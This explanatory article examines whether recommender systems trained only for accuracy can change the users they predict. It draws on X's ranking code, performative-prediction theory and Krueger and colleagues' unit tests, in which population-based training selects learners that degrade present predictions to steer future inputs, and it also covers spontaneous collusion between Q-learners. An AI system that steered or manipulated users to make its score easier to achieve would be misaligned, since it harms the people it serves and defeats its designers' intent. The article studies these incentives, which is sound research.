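# How recommender systems trained only for accuracy can change the users they predict

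## How recommenders predict, learn and are tested

A recommender system, or recommender, predicts how a user will respond to items such as posts, videos, films or products, and uses these predictions to choose what to show. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to an essay by Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Today recommenders order the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter).

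A recommender's accuracy can rise because its predictions get better or because its users get easier to predict. Users can get easier to predict if what they saw changed what they respond to, or if those who were hard to predict stopped using the service. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a version of this worry famous by claiming that feeds make people more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave a more unsettling version, in which nobody has to intend the result. The system doesn't need a goal of keeping people hooked or any ability to plan. Retraining and testing it in the usual way might be enough to make users more predictable.

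Researchers can use mathematics and simulation to work out whether a recommender trained only for accuracy could change the users it predicts. Whether platforms meet the conditions for this depends on how they build and test their systems. Only evidence about people can show whether users have in fact changed in this way. A yes to one of these questions does not establish a yes to the others.

### One post's way to the screen

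X has published much of its recommender's code, so its system is the easiest to follow from the outside. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces one post through the code X released in 2025. The post is a reply by someone with a paid blue checkmark whom the viewer does not follow.

When the viewer opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and the rest from about 35 other sources. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. The system then attaches information to each remaining post, such as the author's checkmark and a measure of how well the post fits the viewer's interests. A machine-learning model uses this information to compute 15 probabilities, one for each way the viewer might respond, such as liking, replying to or reposting the post. The system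 combines these probabilities into one score using a weighted sum. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again if it comes from outside the viewer's network, so a post that meets both conditions keeps about 56% of its score. These are the code's default values, and X can set others in production. Posts that pass a last round of filters for things like spam and gore appear in the timeline alongside advertisements and account suggestions.

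X has since rebuilt the system. According to the documentation X (2026) published with its May code release, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, now computes the probabilities from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The system still starts with candidate posts, predicts the user's responses to each one and combines those predictions in a weighted sum. Some weights are negative, so a high predicted chance of a block, mute or report pushes a post down.

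When the viewer likes the post, replies or scrolls past, the platform logs it, and engineers use the logs to train the next version of the model. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method. Engineers run the model on items whose outcome they already know from the logs, compare the predicted engagement with the actual engagement, and use the difference to adjust the model a little at a time. The logs supply plenty of data. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, if the videos average 20 seconds and the viewer skips half of them.

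Platforms have to retrain their recommenders regularly because new posts keep arriving and users' tastes change. Each time, they refit the predictor on data that people produced while an earlier version was selecting what they saw. Users can mostly respond only to what the feed shows them, so each new model learns from choices that the old model had already narrowed. Knott and colleagues call this a problematic feedback loop. Designers know about it and mix in some items for which the model has no strong prediction, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. They do this partly to find out what else a user might like.

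### What "optimising for engagement" runs together

A platform's recommendations depend on at least three measures: a training loss, a ranking rule and a launch criterion. When people say that a platform "optimises for engagement", they treat these as a single number.

The training loss, or loss, measures how far a model's predictions are from what happened, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Because the loss includes no reward for likes, a model does well whether it correctly gives a post a 2% chance of a like or a 90% chance.

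The platform's preference among reactions enters through the ranking rule, which turns predictions into an order. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating how users would react, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Under those weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.32. A post with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores about 0.27 and ranks below it. In August 2026, X cut the reply weight to 5.0. If we assume for illustration that the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.225, and the order flips even though the predictions and their accuracy haven't changed.

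Companies guard these weights. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, so outsiders could see which responses X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X published working values only on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report. Its main finding is that copying a post's link counted forty times as much as liking it. Platforms tend to adjust such weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, so any published set shows only the values at one time. In 2012 YouTube changed the whole basis of its ranking from a video's chance of a click, which had filled the site with lurid thumbnails, to expected watch time.

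The launch criterion determines whether a new version replaces the old one. Engineers usually train several candidate models, with different inputs and settings, and compare them using A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a system and measure the difference in results. In this "acid test", as Knott and colleagues call it, the company keeps the version that leads most effectively to the behaviour it wants. This is selection, because the company keeps and copies the versions that score best, whatever made them score well.

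As a recent example, the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model for finding candidate videos, which TikTok launched in two steps. The launch results are gains in engagement measured in A/B tests, which are different from improvements in the loss the model was trained on. Engagement with the "vertical" content that the model was built to find rose by about 2.4% at the first launch and a further 1.8% at the second. General engagement showed no significant change at the first launch and rose by 0.0111% at the second.

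For a theory about predictability this matters a great deal. A company can train every one of its models for accuracy and still launch the one that gets the most clicks. It is then selecting for clicks, and more predictable users are at most a side effect. (A/B tests also have biases of their own, which can favour versions for reasons that no one chose.)

### Why accuracy is not engagement

A little arithmetic makes the gap between accuracy and engagement exact. Write *y* = 1 if the user clicks on an item and *y* = 0 if not, and let *p* be the predicted chance of a click. The squared-error loss on that item is (*p* − *y*)². If the true chance of a click is *q*, the average loss is

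*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures the predictor's mistake and is zero when the predicted chance equals the true one. The term *q*(1 − *q*) remains however good the predictor is, because it comes from the user's behaviour, just as knowing a coin's exact odds doesn't tell you how a toss will land. From here on, "predictability" means how low this remaining loss is.

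| True chance of a click | Lowest possible loss per item | Clicks per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1 |

A user who clicks on 90% of items and a user who clicks on 10% are equally predictable, though the first supplies nine times as many clicks. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worthless to an advertiser. Predictability is the same at 90% and 10% whether it is measured by squared error or by logarithmic loss, which engineers commonly use for predicted probabilities.

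Each chance in the table is for a single item, given everything the predictor knows. A user who clicks on every cooking video and nothing else may click half the time overall, but a predictor that can recognise cooking videos will never be wrong about her. The average error is 0.25 for a user who, given what the predictor knows, is equally likely to click or not on every item.

Real feeds fall near the bottom of the table. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. He explains that people are "just not that predictable", meaning that it is hard to tell which posts a user will like. Loss can still be low because clicks are rare. If a user likes one post in a hundred, a predictor that gives every post a 1% chance has a loss of only 0.0099, even though it cannot tell which post the user will like.

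### Two ways to a lower loss

Krueger and colleagues distinguish two ways of raising accuracy, and each shrinks one term in the formula. Better prediction shrinks (*p* − *q*)², while changing the users shrinks the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over whoever is using the service.

A recommender's users can change in two ways. The first is a shift in user base, or covariate shift, which is a change in P(*x*), the mix of users *x* that the system meets. For example, a pub that shows football on every screen will lose the customers who came to talk. The landlord gets better at guessing what the room wants to watch, even though nobody's taste has changed. The second is a shift in tastes, or concept shift, which is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the way a given person responds to a given item. If the radio plays a song every morning for a month, a listener who shrugged at it in the first week may be humming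 it by the fourth.

Krueger and colleagues give two examples involving news. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. Psychologists have also shown that people tend to find a fake story more accurate if they have seen it before, so exposure itself may raise their later interest in such stories.

A recommender's accuracy can improve by the same amount whether users leave or change their behavior. Suppose that half of a service's users click on an item 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If the recommender predicts these probabilities exactly, its average loss is 0.17, and users click on 30 of every 100 items. If the first group leaves, the loss falls to 0.09 and clicks fall to 10 in 100. If that group instead stays and comes to click 90% of the time, the loss also falls to 0.09, but clicks rise to 50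 in 100.

Krueger and colleagues call the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A model that learned to predict car crashes from summer data faces a distributional shift when it snows, but the model did not cause that shift. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does change its own data, and that change is desirable, so the shift is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues object to it in news recommendation because it is a form of cheating there. The designers wanted better predictions of the readers they had, but the accuracy score also improves if the recommender makes readers easier to predict.

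### Why ordinary training leaves the users alone

Standard machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each example comes from the same fixed source, and neither the other examples nor the model's predictions affect it. Under that assumption, a recommender's predictions can't change its users, so the formula's *q* is fixed, like the odds of a coin toss, and only *p* can change.

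The assumption holds during training on a log because the clicks have already happened. Adjusting the model can bring a prediction closer to a recorded click, but it cannot change the click. Training therefore does not reward the model for making next month's users easier to predict, even if the model does so once it is live. This kind of training is myopic, meaning that it rewards only performance on the present step.

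Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. They compare this to memorising the test set, which would always raise a model's score. That incentive is present, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training. Similarly, a recommender would score better if its hard-to-predict users left, but this incentive is hidden from a myopic learner because it never gets the feedback from which it could learn to drive them away.

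A recommender may still drive users away by accident when its incentive to do so is hidden. The incentive also remains, so an apparently harmless change to how engineers train or choose their models can make it affect the recommender's behaviour.

### Drift, selection and planning

That leaves three mechanisms by which a recommender could come to change its users, and they need different things to be true.

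Drift requires only retraining. The recommender shows items that change people a little, the log records their changed behavior, and engineers fit the next model to that log. Each new model therefore reflects whatever changes have occurred. Users may well end up more predictable, but the process includes no incentive that favors this outcome over its opposite.

Selection needs an outer loop, a process that compares whole trained systems and keeps some of them. Suppose that several versions run side by side, each trained myopically, and that one happens to make its users slightly easier to predict. Its measured accuracy will be higher as a result, and engineers or an automatic procedure then copy it without knowing why it scored better. Over many rounds this can favour systems that change people, even though no single system learned that changing people raises its score. This requires that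 the versions differ in how they affect users, that each effect shows in the score of the version that caused it, and that the score measures accuracy or something that rises with it.

A recommender learns to plan only if its training rewards it for later results. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by reward, and a number called the discount factor sets how much future reward counts. At zero, the system is myopic and considers only immediate reward, so reinforcement learning does not always produce planning. Above zero, the system can benefit from showing a dull item today if doing so brings more reward from the user next week. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to manipulate users, in particular to shift their preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.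 A user who clicks on one item in ten is already highly predictable, but a planner rewarded for clicks would still have an incentive to change her so that she clicks more.

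## Retraining and selection compared in a worked example

Drift and selection can move the same user to different endpoints, which we can find with a little algebra. The method comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory about predictions that change what they predict.

Economists worried about such predictions long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish an accurate forecast of the economy, because people would act on it and change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain why with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from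 the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

A recommender's predictions can make themselves more likely to come true. If the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to click. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers head for a road that is predicted to be quiet and make it busier.

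### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) built this feedback into the theory of machine learning. It dropped the usual assumption that data come from a fixed source and let the data depend on the model, so that D(*θ*) is the distribution of data that appears once engineers deploy a model with parameters *θ*. Risk(*θ*, D) is the average loss of model *θ* on data from D. A model's *performative risk* is Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)), its average loss on the data that results from deploying it.

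"The best model" now has two meanings. A model *s* is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that *s* produces:

Risk(*s*, D(*s*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, D(*s*)) for every *θ*.

A model *o* is a *performative optimum* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(*o*, D(*o*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) for every *θ*.

Testing for stability means comparing every model on the data from *s*, while testing for optimality means comparing each model on the data it would produce itself, which engineers generally can't observe without deploying that model. The two definitions are equivalent if predictions have no effect on people.

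Stable models matter for drift because they are where retraining stops. If engineers deploy *s*, collect the resulting data and refit, they get *s* back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least *γ* as the parameters move away from their best values, which gives it one clear minimum. Its slope must change by no more than *β* when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The data, in turn, must shift by no more than *ε* when the parameters move by one unit. If

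*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

then retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In words, people must respond weakly enough to the model that each refit changes it less than the last one did. Without any one of these conditions, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

### One user, two processes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a user clicks on an item with probability *p* = *m* + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the click rate the recommender predicts and *m* is the rate at which she would click if it predicted zero. Each percentage point added to the prediction then raises her actual click rate by half a point. This could happen because the recommender displays items with higher predictions more prominently, or because her taste for the item grows.

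Take *m* = 0.3 and start from *q* = 0. The user clicks 30% of the time, so engineers refit the model to predict 0.3. She now clicks 45% of the time, so the next model predicts 0.45 and the one after that 0.525. The sequence settles at 0.6, where the predicted and actual rates agree and the squared-error loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. (For squared error *γ* and *β* both equal 2, and here *ε* is 0.5, so the distance to 0.6 halves in each round.)

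Now suppose that selection chooses among deployed models by their measured loss. With *p* as the true click rate and *q* as the prediction, the average squared error works out as *p*(1 − 2*q*) + *q*². When we substitute *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*, the squared terms cancel and leave

performative risk = 0.3 − 0.1*q*.

A model that predicts 0.7 therefore beats one that predicts 0.6, a model that predicts 0.8 beats both, and so on up to *q* = 1, where the user clicks 80% of the time and the loss is 0.20. Unlike the stable model, the winning model is wrong about her click rate. It predicts that she will always click, which adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the loss. But the part of the loss that comes from her own unpredictability falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the total is still lower than the stable model's.

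With *m* = 0.1, retraining settles at 0.2 with a loss of 0.16. The performative risk is now 0.1 + 0.3*q*, so selection for accuracy pushes *q* in the other direction, to 0, where the loss is 0.10. The user then clicks 10% of the time, half as often as under retraining. A company that selected for clicks would instead choose *q* = 1 and accept a much higher loss.

| Process | *m* = 0.3: prediction, click rate, loss | *m* = 0.1: prediction, click rate, loss |
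|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.6, 60%, 0.24 | 0.2, 20%, 0.16 |
| Selection for low loss | 1, 80%, 0.20 | 0, 10%, 0.10 |
| Selection for clicks | 1, 80%, 0.20 | 1, 60%, 0.40 |

Whether selecting for accuracy makes people click more or less depends on whether retraining would settle above or below 50%. At *m* = 0.25 it settles at exactly 50%, and the performative risk is the same for every prediction. Narayanan estimates that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, which would put a typical post far below 50%. Under this formula, selecting for accuracy on a real feed would therefore tend to make people click less, which is hard to reconcile with the popular view that feeds hook their users.

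Retraining can also reverse the effect of selection. If engineers repeatedly refit the winning model for *m* = 0.3 on its own data, its prediction falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and gradually returns to 0.6. Selection has a lasting effect only if the versions differ in something that refitting does not change, such as a setting that engineers choose. The engineers can compare the versions themselves or use an automatic procedure such as population-based training, which copies the best performers in a group of learners. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, suggest viewing companies' deployment of models as "human-driven RL", meaning reinforcement learning with people in the loop.

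### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Suppose that a model *φ* is live and engineers replace it with *θ*. Then

Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*))].

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss that results from the new model changing the data, and reducing it is *steering*.

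For the first user, suppose the live model predicts 0.6 and a candidate predicts 0.7. On the existing logs, the candidate's loss is 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the live model. Once deployed, the candidate raises her click rate to 65%, which lowers its loss to 0.23. Relative to the live model, worse learning adds 0.01 to the candidate's loss and steering subtracts 0.02. An engineer will therefore reject the candidate if they test it on logs but keep it if they test it on live users. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, testing on logs leaves the incentive to change users hidden, while choosing between models by their live loss can reveal it.

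*Performative Power* (2022) introduced the term *performative power* for a firm's ability to steer the people who use its service. It is the largest average change in their data that the firm could cause with any action from a given set. Changing the prediction could move the click rate of the user above from 60% to anywhere between 30% and 80%. The drop to 30% is the largest possible change, so the firm's performative power over her click rate is 0.3.

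Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. A firm with no performative power can only learn, not steer, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalised predictions increase it and outside options reduce it. Two firms are enough to bring it to zero, but only if their services are perfect substitutes, a condition that social networks hardly meet.

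Researchers can measure part of this power by swapping the top two items on a page and counting how many clicks move. The count is a lower bound if one user's clicks don't affect another's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report online search experiments in which consistently ranking a result lower distorted the traffic at the top position by as much as 66%. This is good evidence that a platform can move clicks but little evidence that it can change tastes, because someone who clicks on a different result when the first one moves down the page may still have the same tastes.

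### What stability promises users

The convergence proof assumes that people respond gradually, but sometimes they don't. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. With jumps like this, a single stable model may not exist.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem with a theorem that assumes nothing about how people respond. The theorem covers *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model round by round. Regret is the total loss of the models the algorithm deployed, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero. For suitable losses, this is true of common methods such as gradient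 descent and retraining on all past data.

Suppose such an algorithm has deployed *T* models and the platform now picks one of them at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture is stable to within Regret(*T*)/*T*. For gradient descent, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* if the loss is convex, and roughly to (log *T*)/*T* if it is strongly convex, as in the condition on *γ* above. They take this to explain why common learning procedures don't produce runaway feedback loops. However, the result applies to the mixture, and finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even where one exists.

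Stability gives users little assurance. At *q* = 0.6 the model is stable, yet the first user clicks twice as often as she would have if the recommender had predicted zero. Her log looks just like that of someone who always clicked 60% of the time, so the platform's influence on her can't be detected from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "echo chambers" an apt metaphor for stable points because the data there never contradict the model.

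There can also be more than one stable point, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. For example, a user might click 20% of the time if the prediction is below 50%, and 80% of the time otherwise. Predictions of 20% and 80% are then both stable, with the same loss of 0.16, and the starting prediction alone determines whether she ends up clicking rarely or often.

A stable model can even be a poor predictor. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that it can have the highest performative risk of any model. A small change to the example, to *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, has this effect. Retraining then settles at 0.5 with a loss of 0.25, while predictions of 0 and 1 both have a loss of 0.20. The stable model is perfectly calibrated, since the user clicks half the time as predicted, but it can't tell which items she will click on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting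 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved more generally that a predictor can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Selection would move this user away from 50%, and a chance difference between versions could decide whether she ends up clicking 80% of the time or 20%.

### Changing how the user responds

Selection pushes the prediction to 0 or 1 largely because of the number 0.5 in the original formula. Miller and colleagues found that, under a further condition on how the data shift, performative risk is guaranteed to be convex only if *ε* is at most *γ*/(2*β*). For squared error that limit is exactly 0.5, which is why the risk in the example is a straight line. With a weaker response the risk becomes a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point can lie close to the stable model. If *p* = 0.48 + 0.2*q*, retraining still settles at 0.6,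 but selection stops at about 0.63 and the click rate rises by less than one percentage point. Selection for accuracy could therefore have a real effect that is too small to notice.

If the user doesn't respond to the model's predictions at all, *p* stays at 0.3. Retraining reaches a prediction of 0.3 in one step, selection picks the same model, and the loss is 0.21. The platform can then improve only by learning or, if it has many users, by losing the unpredictable ones.

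Selection gains little when a user responds in the opposite direction to the prediction. Suppose that *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*q*, so that she clicks less when the prediction is higher. Retraining overshoots, going from 0 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375 before it settles at 0.4 with a loss of 0.24. Selection moves the prediction only to 0.425 and lowers the loss by about 0.001, because raising the prediction makes her click less. If the reaction is also abrupt, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 for any prediction of one half or more and 1 for any lower one. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

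A slow response hurts selection much more than drift. Farina and Perdomo point to music platforms, where a listener's behaviour depends on the whole history of recommendations, and they extend their theorem to such cases. In the original example with *m* = 0.3, suppose that each round moves the user only a tenth of the way towards 0.3 + 0.5*q*. She is clicking 60% of the time when engineers try out the model that predicts 1. After one round she clicks 62% of the time and the model's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the model it would replace. Its loss doesn't fall below 0.24 until the sixteenth round, so engineers running a short A/B test would reject a model that does better in a long one. Raising the prediction from 0.6 by less than about one percentage point can reduce the loss at once, but by under 0.00003, which would be hard to tell from noise. Retraining doesn't depend on anyone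 detecting a difference. If engineers refit the model after every round, the user's distance from 0.6 shrinks by 5% each time instead of 50%, but she still ends up at 0.6.

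## Small experiments in which selection reveals a hidden incentive

In theory, selecting models by their live loss can favour one that changes people, even if engineers trained every model myopically. Krueger and colleagues built two tiny computer experiments to test whether actual learning algorithms behave this way. They call these experiments "unit tests", the programmers' term for quick checks on one part of a program. The idea goes back to a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

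In both tests, a learner can improve its score by doing the task well or by changing the conditions it will face on the next step. It passes if it sticks to the task. Neither test contains any users. The tests are deliberately trivial so that a learner that can act on the incentive almost certainly will. In a realistic setting, a learner might fail to act on it for uninteresting reasons, such as too little training or too small a network.

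### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They wanted a better way to choose a neural network's hyperparameters, the settings that ordinary training doesn't adjust. One of these is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. Engineers often find good settings by trial and error, and the best setting early in training may be a poor one later.

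Population-based training searches for settings while the models are still learning. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Start many learners in parallel, each with its own parameters and settings.
2. Train each one in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
3. Score every learner.
4. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
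5. Change every learner's settings slightly at random, then return to step 2.

Step 4 copies a learner's parameters, which hold what it has learned, as well as its settings. This matters because ordinary retraining can undo the effect of selection, as it did in the worked example with one user. If the interval between rounds of copying is short, retraining has little time to undo that effect.

The score in step 3 can also differ from the learners' training loss. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as a strength, since engineers often care about a measure that training can't optimise directly. In their machine-translation experiments, they selected learners using BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Their only condition is that the score and the training loss "ought to be correlated".

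### Predicting two random numbers

In the prediction test, the learner has no inputs and must predict two random numbers at every step. One of them, the steady number, always has mean 0 and variance 1. The other, the switchable number, has mean 0 and variance *σ*², unless the learner's previous prediction for the steady number was above 0.5, in which case the switchable number is exactly 0.

The loss is squared error, so a learner that predicts 0 for both numbers has an average loss equal to their combined variance:

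1 + *σ*².

This is the best it can do without influencing anything. Suppose that it instead keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the steady number. That adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to its loss on the steady number, but from the second step onwards it has no loss at all on the switchable one. Its total is about

1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Influence therefore lowers the total loss whenever *σ*² exceeds 0.25. If *σ*² is 1, the loss falls from 2 to 1.25. The learner makes a less accurate prediction now so that it can predict the next outcome with certainty. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, it gives up 0.25 in learning and gains *σ*² from steering.

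Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't teach the learner this trick. It moves each prediction a little towards the number that just appeared. The steady number averages 0, so training pulls its prediction back towards 0 whatever the switchable number does. A high prediction helps only one step later, when training is already correcting a different error. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way passed the test.

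Learners in large populations often failed the test once population-based training was added. Selection used only the loss on the last step of each interval, but that was enough to cause these failures. Some learners will predict above 0.5 by chance, because of where they started or a few high draws in a row. They tend to have a lower loss when it is measured for selection, so the procedure copies them.

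### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous action, which it can't see. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point on the next step.

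| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. But a learner that always defects stays in the top row and earns −1/2 at every step, which is less than the 0 it would earn by always cooperating and staying in the bottom row.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner trained only on its present reward would avoid accepting a worse result now in return for easier conditions later. A recommender makes this trade if it shows a poorly predicted item today because the item will make the user more predictable tomorrow. Confusingly, making the trade is called cooperation, so a learner that cooperates fails the test.

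The learner has a single parameter, its probability of defecting. It was trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. The discount factor was zero, so only immediate reward counted, and training should push the learner towards defection, which always earns more immediately.

Learners almost never came to prefer cooperation without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training if the population was large and the interval between selections was short. Selection again used only the reward on the last step of the interval.

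Short intervals between rounds of selection allow more rounds for the same amount of training. Large populations are more likely to contain a few extreme learners for selection to copy. The effect of size can be estimated because each learner's parameter starts at a random value from a standard normal distribution. The most cooperative learner typically starts out cooperating about 82% of the time in a population of 10, and about 96% of the time in a population of 1,000.

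The rewards were the same whether or not the learners passed. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only what a system should achieve, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the system achieves it. This implies that an engineer can't tell from a recommender's loss function alone whether the recommender will change its users.

### Two reasons why selection favours cooperation

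Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations for these failures, and they ran a separate control experiment for each.

One factor is that the outer loop works over a longer time than the training inside it. If the interval is ten steps, a learner that cooperates throughout has already collected most of the benefits of its earlier cooperation by the time it is scored. An experiment isolated this effect by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which makes sense because the total over a single step is just the present reward, and that always favours defection.

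Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, because a learner's current and previous actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably in the bottom row of the table, while a habitual defector is probably in the top row. Comparing their rewards on a single step therefore means comparing 0 with −1/2. The cooperator scores higher even though its latest action lowered its reward by half a point.

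Krueger and colleagues give an example of how this can protect cooperation. Five learners cooperate, and each earns 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, the highest score, so the procedure replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy defects and also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. But the original defector now earns −1/2, because it has defected twice in a row.

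The defectors die out a few steps further down the table. On the third step, both earn −1/2, less than any of the three cooperators. A cooperator replaces one defector immediately and the second one two steps later. Defecting is advantageous only on the step after a switch, because the defector is then subject to the conditions it created.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for cooperation to start. A lone cooperator among habitual defectors gets the lowest possible score, −1, on its first step, and the procedure may overwrite it before it can benefit. Selection can favor cooperation only if some learners have already cooperated for more than one step, which is another reason to expect more failures in large, varied populations.

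### A myopic learner that fails without selection

Krueger and colleagues then dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning to show that correlation alone could be enough. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here it chose at random 10% of the time to keep trying both actions. The discount factor was again zero.

If the two previous actions were equally likely, the learner would estimate 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But a Q-learner tends to repeat its actions. While it prefers to defect, it defects 95% of the time, so most of its experience comes from the top row of the table. We can calculate that its estimates should approach −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating. In the runs that passed, Krueger and colleagues observed about −0.45 and −0.92.

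In 10 of 30 runs the learner mostly cooperated instead, and both estimates stayed close to −0.07. In the failed runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted first, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. The learner's behavior keeps the two estimates close together. During a long stretch of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 1/2, so the estimate for defecting rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. The learner then starts to defect regularly and earns −1/2 at almost every step. Because it now defects so often, the estimate for defecting falls quickly, while the estimate for cooperating hardly changes and is soon the higher of the two again.

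To get these failures, Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner one artificial memory of defecting right after an earlier defection, with its reward of −1/2, and set its initial previous action to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, the learner always came to defect. The figure of 10 in 30 therefore doesn't measure how often Q-learning fails in general, but it shows that a learner that optimizes only immediate reward can end up behaving as if it also optimized future reward.

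Economists have found the same pattern while studying whether pricing algorithms might collude. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma with each other and have no memory of past moves. Each player can put two dollars into a pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. The learners can settle into a pattern in which their estimates for the two actions coincide and they cooperate at least half the time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". For learners that start with identical estimates, they proved that it can happen only if the rate of random exploration is below

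1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*).

The learners always end up defecting above that rate, while below it the outcome depends on their starting estimates, which fits the sensitivity that Krueger and colleagues found. The fraction under the root compares what a player loses by cooperating with what the other player gains. In the test against one's own past, the loss is 1/2 and the gain is 1, which would put the critical rate at about 29%, above the 10% that Krueger and colleagues used. The comparison is rough, but a learner's recent self is a lot like an opponent with identical estimates. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) likewise reports that two such learners always have a defecting equilibrium and, for some exploration rates, another where the estimates are equal.

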